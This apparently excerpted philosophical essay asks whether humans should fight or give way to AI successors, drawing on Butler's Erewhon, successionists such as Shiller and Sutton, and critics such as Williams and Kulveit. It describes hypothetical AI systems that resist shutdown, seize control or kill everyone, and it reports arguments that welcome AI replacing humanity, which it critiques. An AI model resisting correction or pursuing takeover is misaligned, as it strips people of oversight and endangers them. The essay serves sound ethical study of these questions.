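# Whether and When Humans Should Fight Artificial Successors That Threaten Their Existence

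## What is the question, and where does it come from?

An artificial successor is an artificial system, or a population of them, that could replace humanity as the dominant intelligent agent on Earth. Writers have asked since at least 1863 what people should do if they are building one. Some would welcome it, and others would destroy the machines long before they could hurt anybody. People who hold a view between these two must decide when to fight, and that question has become more pressing as companies build increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

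Suppose a developer has just trained a new system. It writes most of the company's software, runs experiments with little supervision and finds holes in computer networks faster than the security staff can. It has harmed nobody. Some of the staff think that the next version, or the one after it, could manage without people and prevent them from switching it off. Others think this is fantasy. Deleting the system today would mean giving up a very useful product based on a guess. But if the company waits for better evidence, it may get conclusive evidence only when the system successfully resists being switched off, and by then it will be too late to delete it.

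In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, Wolf Tivy (2023) describes raising a version of this problem with a dinner guest who held that a machine is only a tool. Tivy asked what happens if you get into a fight with the tool. You might need to wage a war to shut down a program smarter than you, and you might lose. The guest found the idea absurd, believing that only humans have that kind of agency. Tivy admits that the discussion is speculative, but he makes a more solid point about how engineers usually make things safe, which is by letting them fail, switching them off, clearing up and trying again. That method needs an off switch that works, and Tivy argues that nobody can count on one when the failed machine is smarter than its makers and defends itself.

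### What a system can do and what it is after

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. A weak chatbot can be misaligned without endangering anyone. A successor need not be misaligned, because machines that did exactly what their owners asked could still gradually take over the work and the decisions until people had no influence left. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can be local, as when a company loses control of one copy running on a stranger's server while the rest of the world remains far stronger than that copy.

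Two further terms describe only what a system can do. A system has the capacity to harm once it could seriously harm humans if it acted against them. Later, it has the capacity to prevail once humans could no longer defeat or stop it. The interval is the time between these two points, when the system is a threat but humans can still defeat it.

A system might have both capacities and never use either. The capacity to prevail also depends on how good human defences are, how much machinery people could switch off and still feed themselves, and whether other AI systems would help them. So the same system could be unbeatable in one decade and beatable in another. If the interval lasts for years, people can wait for a real threat, but if it lasts for days, waiting is close to giving in. Nobody has measured the interval, and it may be impossible to measure in advance.

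### Four things that "fighting" can mean

People who argue about fighting a successor often have different acts in mind.

- Refusing to build. Nobody makes the system. There is nothing to attack, and the price is whatever good the system would have done.
- Halting development. People have built something and stop making it stronger. They may go on using what they have.
- Shutting down a running system. Operators switch off or delete a system that does not resist. This may still wrong the system if it has moral status, which is to say if its interests count for their own sake.
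- Using force against a system that resists. People cut its power, attack the computers it runs on or destroy the buildings that house them, while it works to stop them.

Humans go to war with a machine, and risk losing to it, only when they use force against a system that resists. But refusing to build the machine can also lead to violence, because a state that bans a technology has to enforce the ban on people who want it, at home and perhaps abroad, and those people may fight back. A ban meant to avoid war with machines can therefore start a war among humans, as it does in the oldest worked-out story on the subject.

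### Butler's call for war

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applies the theory of evolution to engines and clocks.

Butler begins by comparing the lever, which he treats as the first machine, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. Machines advanced from one to the other far faster than animals and plants evolve. He proposes that machines form a new kingdom of life, which grew out of the animal kingdom much as plants once grew out of minerals, and that usefulness to man has shaped them as natural selection shapes living species. The small, intricate pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive the clock to extinction.

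He uses this to answer a question he says people often debate, which is what creature will succeed man as the dominant one on earth. He answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He says people give machines more power every day, along with self-regulating devices that will do for them what intellect has done for humans. He predicts that over the ages humans will become the inferior race, in self-control as well as in strength, because the machines will not feel envy, greed or guilt.

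In the middle of the letter, Butler is surprisingly cheerful about this. He expects man to be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and thinks man will probably live better tame than he does wild. Machines will have good reason to treat people kindly, he argues, because they need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He calls the interests of the two races inseparable. He allows that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, but thinks this is very remote.

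Butler then reverses his argument. He says that more people every day spend their lives tending machines, and he thinks it beyond doubt that machines will in time hold real supremacy. He concludes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". Anyone who wishes the species well should destroy every machine, without exception, and humans should return to their primeval condition. If someone objects that this is impossible at present, Butler replies that the objection proves "the mischief is already done", because humans have raised a race of beings that they cannot destroy and have accepted their own bondage.

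Butler says that life under the machines would probably be pleasant, but he never explains why people should go to war to avoid it. He objects to humans losing their supremacy, and he assumes that supremacy is worth more than comfort.

Butler's closing inference is also hasty. Being unable to destroy every machine would show that people depend on machinery in general, but they might still be able to scrap a particular engine or decline to build a better one. He also moves from people being unable to destroy the machines to their being unwilling, and these problems call for different remedies. Still, his argument has some merit. No engine of 1863 could attack anybody, so if such engines were already beyond human power to destroy, it was because people could no longer live without them. Machines could then become impossible to remove before they could do any harm, leaving no interval in which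 they were dangerous but still removable. Anyone who plans to wait for a visible threat has to consider this kind of dependence as well as open attack.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of it, since the letter is plainly playful. But in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon, or Over the Range*, he regretted that some reviewers had read his chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd.

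### What the Erewhonians did

Those chapters grew out of the letter. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that he rewrote and enlarged it in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*. He developed it again for the novel, published in 1872. The narrator of *Erewhon* visits a country that gave up most of its machinery about five hundred years earlier, and he translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so.

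The Erewhonian writer argues more carefully than Cellarius did. In *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's opening chapter, he says he is frightened by how fast machines are turning into something else, though he fears none of the existing ones. He asks whether people should watch that movement closely and have it "checked while we can still check it", and whether this requires them to destroy the most advanced machines in use, which he admits are harmless in themselves. He is arguing for acting before machines can do harm, and his argument rests entirely on how fast they are changing.

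He is also more open about the harm that giving up machines would do. In *The Machines*, the concluding chapter, he says that steam power has allowed the population to grow. Withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food, and would lead to anarchy. He thinks people must choose between suffering greatly now and slowly sinking to the rank of beasts.

He complains that many of his countrymen would accept the demotion, and he sets out their reasoning at length. They think the machines will be good masters because they will need servants, and that the change is perhaps ten thousand years off. They also argue that most people will put up with any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and that the change will come too gradually for human and machine desires ever to clash sharply enough to cause a fight. This is an early description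 of what is now called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through step-by-step replacement, without any attack. The writer hardly answers the argument. He says only that he has nothing in common with people who reason this way, and that the thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him. He expects others to share his horror, and in the novel enough of them do for his view to prevail.

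David Gillott points out in *Death by Mangle* that the writer first proposes to destroy all machines but later settles for less. By the end he asks for a stop to all further mechanical progress and the destruction of every improvement of the past three hundred years, though he would have liked to go back another two hundred. This answers the objection that Cellarius had dismissed, because even if total war on machinery is impossible, people can still set a limit and keep to it.

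Butler gives the other side one serious spokesman, a second author who holds that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view there is no rival race to fight, and someone who smashes machines is cutting off parts of himself. Tivy's dinner guest made much the same argument a century and a half later. The argument is strong for spades and trains, which do only what a person has set them to do. It weakens as machines come to choose their own steps towards a goal, which limbs do not do.

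The Erewhonians sided with the first author. After years of argument, much of it over a type of mangle that washerwomen used, they decided to destroy everything invented in the preceding 271 years, a limit that just included the mangle. In *The Colleges of Unreason*, the narrator learns that this led to many years of civil war between machinists and anti-machinists, which reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists used every known improvement in weaponry and invented several more. They won, wiped out all opposition, wrecked the complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and all treatises on mechanics. Some fragments survived, and three centuries later antiquaries were digging them up for museums and working out what each machine had done, though by then hardly anyone wanted to use them.

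The Erewhonians halted development and destroyed machines that could not resist, and all of the bloodshed was between humans. A novel is not evidence of how much harm a real ban would do, but this one shows that an early ban is a coherent policy, and that its author thought it could be ruinous even against machines that did not fight back. Later critics of human replacement have cited the story with more enthusiasm. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* contrasts the Erewhonians with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and treats their refusal as the obvious response to him. The essay concedes that refusing may be hard if most people come to want what the advocates of replacement offer.

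### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The Erewhonian writer could call the most advanced machines of his day harmless, but that is harder to say of the leading AI systems of late 2026. On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test yet, a simulation of the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), the test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model, in which the company rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI also rates it High for AI self-improvement, a first among the models it has released to outside users.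 The self-improvement rating matters for the developer in the opening example, because a system that helps to build its own replacement could shorten the time left for deciding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

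There are reasons to discount some of this. The British test had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks, although the institute regards its findings as a lower limit on what the models can do. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI systems' abilities because they tend to use tidy tasks with a clear right answer. He cites data on OpenAI's own use of AI, which show that the length of task its systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had implied. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors unusual access and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Even those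 who saw it could plausibly interpret much of that evidence in several ways.

The strongest systems seem able to do some harm, at least against poorly defended computer networks. Nobody has shown that any system could defeat humanity, and breaking into one simulated company is very far from that.

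## Should humans give way to a successor better than themselves?

In *Erewhon*, a writer who wants the machines destroyed offers his contented countrymen little argument beyond his horror at being surpassed. Some philosophers and computer scientists now say they feel no such horror. They hold successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial successors to replace humanity. If they are right, fighting a successor may be wrong no matter when people do it, so we need to consider the successionists' argument before asking when to fight.

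### Shiller's argument from future generations

Philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) begins with a judgement most people share, that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own benefit if later generations lost far more than we gained. This judgement raises a well-known puzzle. A different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so those who grow up in the hotter world would not have existed under the better policy. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly say that the bad policy harmed them. Most people condemn the policy anyway. Shiller calls the rule behind their verdict the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who they will be.

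Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts this rule should also accept a Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, again even if this changes who they will be. Many people would resist this inference, because harming someone seems worse than failing to help. Shiller answers that the difference disappears when our choice determines who will exist. No particular person ends up better or worse off, so a ban on lowering well-being can only forbid choosing the world with less of it, which is the same as requiring us to choose the world with more. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so if harms counted and benefits did not, almost all such policies would be forbidden.

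To this he adds two assumptions that he does not try to prove. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. They will also find it comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. The argument then runs as follows:

1. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so at low cost to ourselves, whoever those generations turn out to be.
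2. Human lives are far from the best lives possible, and we will be able to make artificial creatures whose lives come much closer.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support more well-being if we spent them on these creatures than if we spent them on people.
4. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
5. We should therefore engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to the artificial creatures.

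Under Shiller's proposal, people would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He rules out forcing the change on living people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. He does not say whether humans have a duty to do this, but he calls it the good and decent thing for the species to do, and allows that individuals may keep a right to have natural children.

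He also answers some obvious objections. To the objection that imperfection makes life richer, he replies that designers can give the new creatures whichever imperfections benefit them most, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had already found the best mixture. To those who would rather improve humans, he replies that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and that even a perfected human would need farmland. To those who value variety, he says that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than people do, and that a small number of humans could live on to add to the variety. This last concession is larger than he suggests, because it allows the human species to survive.

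Step 4 is weaker than it looks. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in which all humans become infertile. Everyone now alive lives out a normal life, but no one else is ever born. Scheffler expects this news to devastate people, including those who never wanted children, because so much of what they do makes sense only if others will carry it on. If he is right, how much the last humans would lose in a comfortable extinction depends on whether they see the artificial creatures as carrying on what they do. Shiller thinks they need not despair, since they would have their artificial progeny for company. But people who don't see the machines as progeny would be making a very large sacrifice, which the beneficence principle does not require, so the argument works best on people who already accept its conclusion.

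Another problem with step 3 is that it would justify endless replacement. It treats a human life as a poor use of resources because something better could use them. The first artificial creatures would also be a poor use of resources once someone could design creatures that were happier or needed less, and they would have to make way too. Shiller comes close to accepting this kind of result. In a footnote, he says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible as his own, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures as well. This fits poorly with his suggestion elsewhere in the paper that a well-off artificial population could return much of the planet to nature.

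Shiller invites readers who cannot accept his conclusion to treat the paper as a disproof of one of its assumptions. They might deny that anyone can create artificial minds or know that they have done so, insist that something in human beings is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations very little. He thinks doubt about artificial minds is reasonable but risky to rely on, since a better science of the mind could remove it without settling the moral question.

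### Other reasons to welcome a successor

Ten years earlier, the philosopher Eric Dietrich recommended the same exit in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) because of human wrongdoing. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species, and that they cheat, rape and murder often enough for this to be statistically normal. He attributes the worst of this behaviour, including rape, to evolution. He claims that having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with langurs, monkeys among whom a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered. If such behaviour is innate, he argues, education will either fail to remove it or require draconian measures. He concludes that people should build machines that have only humanity's good qualities, which he calls *Homo sapiens* 2.0, and then make way for them.

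Many scientists reject the theory of rape that Dietrich relies on, but his argument would be weak even if the theory were true. A disposition can have an evolutionary origin and still respond to laws and upbringing. Murder rates, for example, differ enormously between societies whose members share the same evolved psychology. Extinction is also an odd response to guilt, because the people it would prevent from existing have done nothing wrong. And if the main complaint is the harm humans do to other species, humans could end it by going extinct without building any machines. Dietrich wants the machines because they would keep art and science going, so he values much of what he proposes to end.

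Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), argues that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He encourages people to take pride in it. His argument, which he set out to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He says the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets and then to life, and is now passing from beings that copy themselves to designed beings. The abstract of a talk by Sutton (2026), *The future of AI*, recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

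Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, makes a more selective case. He campaigns for what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be its best carrier. He thinks that if an AI could spread consciousness much further and have forms of experience that humans cannot imagine, people should let it. One researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that he would not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

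These advocates would not all welcome the same machine. A brilliant system that felt nothing could fulfil all four of Sutton's steps, but Shiller would have no reason to make way for it, and by Faggella's own account it would fail to carry on what he wants a successor to preserve.

### Would anyone be there?

Shiller supports his assumption about consciousness with a short argument. Engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If neural activity controls everything a person does, and artificial parts can do the same work, someone could assemble those parts into a creature that behaves just as people do. People would then be under strong pressure to believe that it also feels as they do, much as they credit other animals with experiences because those animals behave like humans and seem to have similar processes behind their behaviour.

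Danaher is less worried about whether artificial offspring would be conscious. People cannot observe one another's consciousness, so they infer it from behaviour and from analogy with themselves, and he sees no reason to apply a stricter rule to artificial offspring. He thinks the possibility that they feel nothing should cause no more worry than the same possibility for future human children.

But the analogy is much closer for human children, who have brains like their parents', came about in the same way, and weren't built to imitate anyone. Developers train today's language models on huge amounts of human writing, so a model would probably talk like a conscious being whether or not it was one. Jan Kulveit points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that an AI persona that claims to be conscious, or forms a bond with a user, can get more help and attention from people and so tends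 to spread. He adds that AI companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. A chatbot's reports about its inner life are therefore weak evidence either way.

Shiller's argument also requires far more confidence about machine consciousness than anyone would need before treating a machine kindly, and no one has that confidence now. A couple who raise a robot child that turns out to feel nothing have made a sad mistake in a world still full of people. But if humanity makes the same mistake about its successor and then dies out, there may be nobody left who feels anything.

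### Would their lives be good, and would they last?

Shiller requires successors to be conscious and to live much better lives than humans do. He assumes that designers can choose the successors' traits. Dietrich imagines researchers discovering the algorithms of the human mind and removing the parts that make people behave abominably. Developers do not build today's AI systems that way. They train a very large network, test the result and try to correct it, and they understand little of how it works inside. Sutton describes AI as designed intelligence whose workings people understand, unlike children, whom people can make without understanding how they work. That may become true one day, but it overstates how well people understand AI now.

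Dietrich considers another way in which his own machines could have empty lives. To keep them from dividing the world into favoured and despised groups, their makers would give them a purely scientific outlook from the start. They would never have believed that the sun was a god or thunder a hammer, and they would not have struggled for their knowledge. Perhaps nothing would awe them, and without awe they might produce no art and no real science. Dietrich replies that philosophy would lead them to wonder, because they would find consciousness, free will and the basis of morality as baffling as people do. This answer is appealing, but it assumes that machines will be moved by problems they cannot solve, when they might just as well set them aside.

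The worry is greater if nobody manages to choose the machines' values. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI might not be sentient, and that a sentient one would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone on Earth, then the inhabitants of other worlds, and builds galaxy after galaxy of puppet shows that follow quirks left over from its training. The shows are extremely complex, since no two are alike, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Soares is responding to people who say they would be content with any future that was complex or intelligent enough.

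Yudkowsky and Soares state their forecast with more confidence than the evidence supports, because no one has built such a system and examined what goals it had. But they can damage Shiller's case without being certain. He recommends an irreversible act because of how good he expects the successors' lives to be, so he has the burden of showing that they will be good.

The successors would also have to survive. Like Butler's machines, today's AI systems depend on human labour, in their case for electricity, chips and buildings. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, believe that an AI self-sufficient in energy is a long way off, unless it can produce highly capable robots from scratch. A system might be able to wreck human civilisation well before it could run a power station, and it would then not last long itself. Even a self-sufficient system would need a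 way to correct its errors. Human generations differ from their parents and correct some of their parents' errors. An AI that protected its goals against every change could keep its errors for as long as it existed, and one that rewrote itself too freely could lose whatever had made it worth building.

### Does winning show worth?

Some people would say that none of this matters, because a being able to displace humanity has proved that it is better. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, comes close to this view. In a passage Kulveit quotes, he writes that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more energy, and that his movement aims to help this process along.

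Evolutionary success shows only that something was good at surviving and reproducing under the conditions of the time. A virus that killed every human would have beaten us, but nobody would call it our superior. Successionists have particular reason to agree. Shiller says that evolution selected human traits because they helped our ancestors to survive, and that our ancestors' lives were often nasty and short as a result. Dietrich blames evolution for the worst things people do. Both condemn humanity by a standard other than success, so they have to judge its successors by the same standard.

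Sutton told Patel that some of the possible successions would be good and others bad, so he does not quite claim that the winner deserves to win. But he moves quickly from saying that succession will happen to asking people to feel good about it, and the fact that something will happen is little reason to welcome it. Doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies. His four steps also don't establish much. No body speaks for humanity at present, but people could change that. And even if the most intelligent beings do tend to gain power, that does not settle how soon it will happen or whether anyone has to die.

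Patel accepted all four steps but was still uneasy. He said that if people learned the next generation of humans would be Nazis, they would not hand over power to it just because it was human. He also compared AI to a revolution, and said that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar should still have asked what would replace him. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over the world, that he thinks its present state is pretty bad, and that humans should not feel that being here first entitles them to a good future. More significantly, he conceded that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point. Applied consistently, this principle would rule out most of the ways a successor might take over.

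He has sometimes sounded less particular. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him asking an audience to imagine that the AIs kill everyone instead of cooperating, and to consider whether that would be so bad.

### Why the view spreads

People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and go on building it. Kulveit thinks this tension explains much of successionism's appeal. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. People find the prospect of obsolescence sad and that of extinction dreadful, but after two centuries of progress they also expect good things from technology. These feelings conflict, and an idea that reconciles them has an advantage over competing ideas whether or not it is true. Successionism does this by treating AI as humanity's rightful heir, which makes the engineer who builds it a hero on the right side of history and means that humanity's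 replacement is nothing to grieve about.

Kulveit argues that successionism draws on attitudes already present in the culture. These include disgust at human cruelty, guilt about the environment, and a long and honourable habit of extending moral concern to groups that people once excluded, which successionists now apply to machines. AI systems may also promote the view, since chatbots already talk to users about human-AI partnership and cosmic evolution.

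None of this shows that successionism is false, since people can believe a true thing because it comforts them, and Kulveit says he will not examine whether it is true. A commenter under the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write a very similar essay about the spread of AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping worries about the spread of ideas of AI doom. Successionists also explain away their critics. Shiller, for example, attributes dislike of his conclusion to the kind of attachment that biases people towards their own sex or race.

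Such explanations can properly be used to show that an idea's popularity is no evidence for it, if the idea would be popular among AI developers whether or not it was true. It may be alarming that engineers at leading companies are at peace with human extinction, but their attitude is no evidence that extinction would be acceptable.

Kulveit does argue against the view itself in an appendix, and one of his points applies to nearly everything above. Some form of succession may one day be desirable, but it doesn't follow that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. At its strongest, Shiller's paper supports only the claim that some form could be desirable. To justify racing to build the next system, people would need to show that the likely forms are good.

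### Is it a prejudice to side with humans?

Suppose, though, that we were certain the machines were conscious, happy, kind and built to last, and that they would use the Earth better than people do. The impartial case for stepping aside would then look strong, and the only reason left against it might be that we are human. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for resisting a future that belonged to digital minds. Speciesism means favouring one's own species simply because it is one's own, and people who use the word intend a comparison with racism.

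Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in a lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death. He denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans could be important, and he thinks people who conclude that humans are therefore unimportant are still judging from that point of view. He argues that things are important to someone, and human beings are important to human beings. So a person can put humans first without believing anything flattering about humanity's place in the universe.

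Williams also rejects the comparison between favoring humans and racism. When someone asks why we should help a stranger, people openly give "he's a human being" as a reason and accept it from each other. Racists have seldom relied on "he's white" alone. They usually justified their treatment of others with false claims about intelligence or character. Williams takes this as a sign that membership of the human species has a legitimate place in ethical life that race has never had.

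Williams then imagines aliens arriving on Earth. They are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, they know human history well, and they conclude that this part of the universe will not go better until humans are removed. A strict impartialist who accepted their reasoning would have to help them. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?", and he does not find it shameful to answer that one is on the human side.

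Peter Singer, who did most to popularise the charge of speciesism, has replied that people ask Williams's question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make anyone who doubts the cause look like a traitor. This is a serious objection. If fair outsiders judged a brutal tribe, its members' loyalty would not make the tribe right. Williams also relies on what people now accept as a reason, and in some societies "he's one of our own" has settled matters in ways that nobody should defend.

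Still, the charge of prejudice is not enough to establish the impartialist's conclusion. Racism is wrong chiefly because of what it does to its victims, and a decision not to create a successor has no such victims. It is also hard to believe that benevolent aliens who understood humans so well would find no better option than removing them. Williams shows that a person can side with humanity without being mistaken about the universe, but he does not show that the aliens would be mistaken, and they could ask each other the same question and answer it in their own favour.

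### Preferring one's own

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but says her objection does not depend on one. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not want her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently.

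She does not object to change as such. She can accept descendants as different from us as we are from apes, provided that each generation endorses the next and nothing replaces a generation all at once. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thinks how successors come about matters as well as what they are like.

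One commenter answered that he has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that having a preference by nature does not settle whether to act on it, but most people who examine their love for their family decide to keep it, and few decide to keep their vindictiveness. The commenter also suggested that the wiser successionists may be imagining a being they would love as Panickssery would love her grandchildren. If people did come to love artificial beings that way, her argument would lose much of its force, since she appeals to what people care about. But a developer should not assume this on their behalf before they have found it out for themselves.

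Panickssery leaves the limits of the family comparison largely unexplored. Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, but they may not kill the stranger's child to give their own a better life. Partiality towards humans can therefore justify declining to build a successor or refusing to hand over the Earth, but it gives no general permission to mistreat artificial minds that already exist, if they have moral status. Panickssery also says it would be odd to expect other people to prefer her family to their own, and artificial beings with a similar attachment could say the same about their kind. Partiality explains why each side may stand up for itself, but not how to settle a conflict between them.

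She traces the problem to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, because it implies that people should accept replacement by an AI that really did maximise value. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses similar reasoning to challenge AI's critics. Many of them justify delay by the enormous number of future humans that an AI catastrophe would prevent from existing. For a utilitarian, however, the loss also depends on what would exist instead. If a vast population of happy machines replaced humanity, something valuable could still remain, and anyone who still opposed the replacement would have to either doubt that the machines would be happy or care about humans for some further reason.

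### The people who have not agreed

Another reason against giving way is that nobody has asked the roughly eight billion people now alive. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionism could mainly be put into practice by force or trickery, neither of which would make it right.

Living people have a right not to be killed or deprived of their future for the sake of a better use of the planet. Shiller accepts this when he excludes force. A successionist might reply that the living are a tiny minority compared with the trillions of blissful beings who could come after them. But beings who do not exist have no claim to be created, and no one is wronged if they never are. The climate example shows that a choice can be bad without wronging anyone in particular, so there may well be a reason to bring about better lives, but it is weaker than the right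 of living people.

Because of this restriction, Shiller's argument, the most careful one for human replacement, does not support a system that attacks, or a company that builds a system able to seize control and does not ask the people it would displace. Someone could accept his whole argument and still resist a successor that came by force, although how far that resistance may go depends on the ethics of self-defence. The argument applies more directly to a peaceful replacement, in which people gradually choose artificial children over biological ones.

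Kulveit also appeals to the dead, who struggled and sacrificed so that their descendants could live. This argument is less persuasive. Earlier generations would have objected to many things their descendants were right to do, so their objections are not decisive.

Estimates of how many people would agree to be succeeded are mostly guesswork. Vox's reporter thinks the average person would probably find the symposium's answers repugnant. Panickssery believes most people share her wish to have descendants. A commenter under her post guessed that opinions vary so much that no outcome could please more than half of the population. The guests at Faggella's symposium show that some people in influential jobs are sympathetic, but he chose whom to invite, so his guest list can't show how common the view is among AI researchers. A useful survey would need several questions, because someone who welcomes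 artificial descendants living alongside humans may be appalled by the end of humanity. A single question about AI "succeeding" us would count that person as a supporter.

### Valuing other minds without making way

People can refuse to step aside for AI and still care about nonhuman minds, though successionists often write as if they can't. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and they think humanity should build superintelligence someday. They oppose building it now because they expect the result to be bad for everyone, including any other minds that might have existed. An AI that did not value variety could take all the resources within its reach and leave no room for other civilisations. So people who want a strange and diverse future have a particular reason not to give control of it to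 the first powerful system.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that protecting people alive today does not conflict with caring about the long-term future, since backing off from building a successor serves both. This is the strongest reply to successionism for now because it requires no preference for humans, though it does depend on their forecast. If engineers learned how to build a successor that was reliably kind and welcomed other forms of life, caring about all minds would no longer be a reason against creating it. They would still object to killing anyone to make room for it, but that objection would rely on the rights of the living, as Kulveit's does.

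Danaher goes further and gives humans a reason to want artificial offspring. He starts from Scheffler's claim that our lives draw much of their meaning from the people who will live after us. He argues that those who continue our projects need not be human, as long as they have similar values and interests and keep up science, art and the effort to reduce suffering. Artificial offspring could do this and would be less vulnerable to disease and decay, so they might be a safer way to ensure that our projects continue. He says this would make our present lives more meaningful, but that competing moral obligations could outweigh this benefit.

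Danaher's argument is no reason for humans to give way. He allows that biological and artificial offspring could exist side by side, and two lines of descendants are harder to wipe out than one. He also requires successors to share enough of our values to care about what we cared about, a condition many would fail. A misaligned system therefore could not give anyone's life the meaning he describes, however long it lasted.

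Lavazza and Vilaça argue that people should build humanoid robots to carry humanity's value forward only if a slow disaster, such as climate change or a series of incurable epidemics, brings humanity to the edge of extinction. In their view, humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and people should preserve the species. They cite the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, then life on Earth matters on a cosmic scale, and humans probably matter most of all. Panickssery, reasoning differently, also thinks a worthy successor would be worth attempting if extinction were nearly certain, and objects to choosing one when it is not.

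Kahane's argument gives them less support than they need. It holds that humans are precious because they are sentient and can do remarkable things, but a successor could have both qualities to a higher degree. To rule out trading humanity for such a successor, they have to rely on the word "absolute", which they assert more than they defend. They also suggest that a superintelligent AI that destroyed humanity might count as a "super-successor", since it would contain much of what humans had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants both good and bad. But a machine could hold a perfect record of human civilisation and use it only to pursue its own goals. If an heir has to carry on what people valued, knowing what they valued is not enough, and killing them all would be strong evidence that the machine did not care.

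## May a creator destroy what it has made in self-defence?

Even someone who accepts Shiller's case for replacing humanity may resist a successor that attacks, but the right to resist has limits. Being allowed to fight off a mugger does not mean you may shoot him as he runs away or set fire to his street. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out conditions that distinguish defence from other violence, mostly for conflicts between people. AI adds a complication, because the people defending themselves also made the thing that threatens them.

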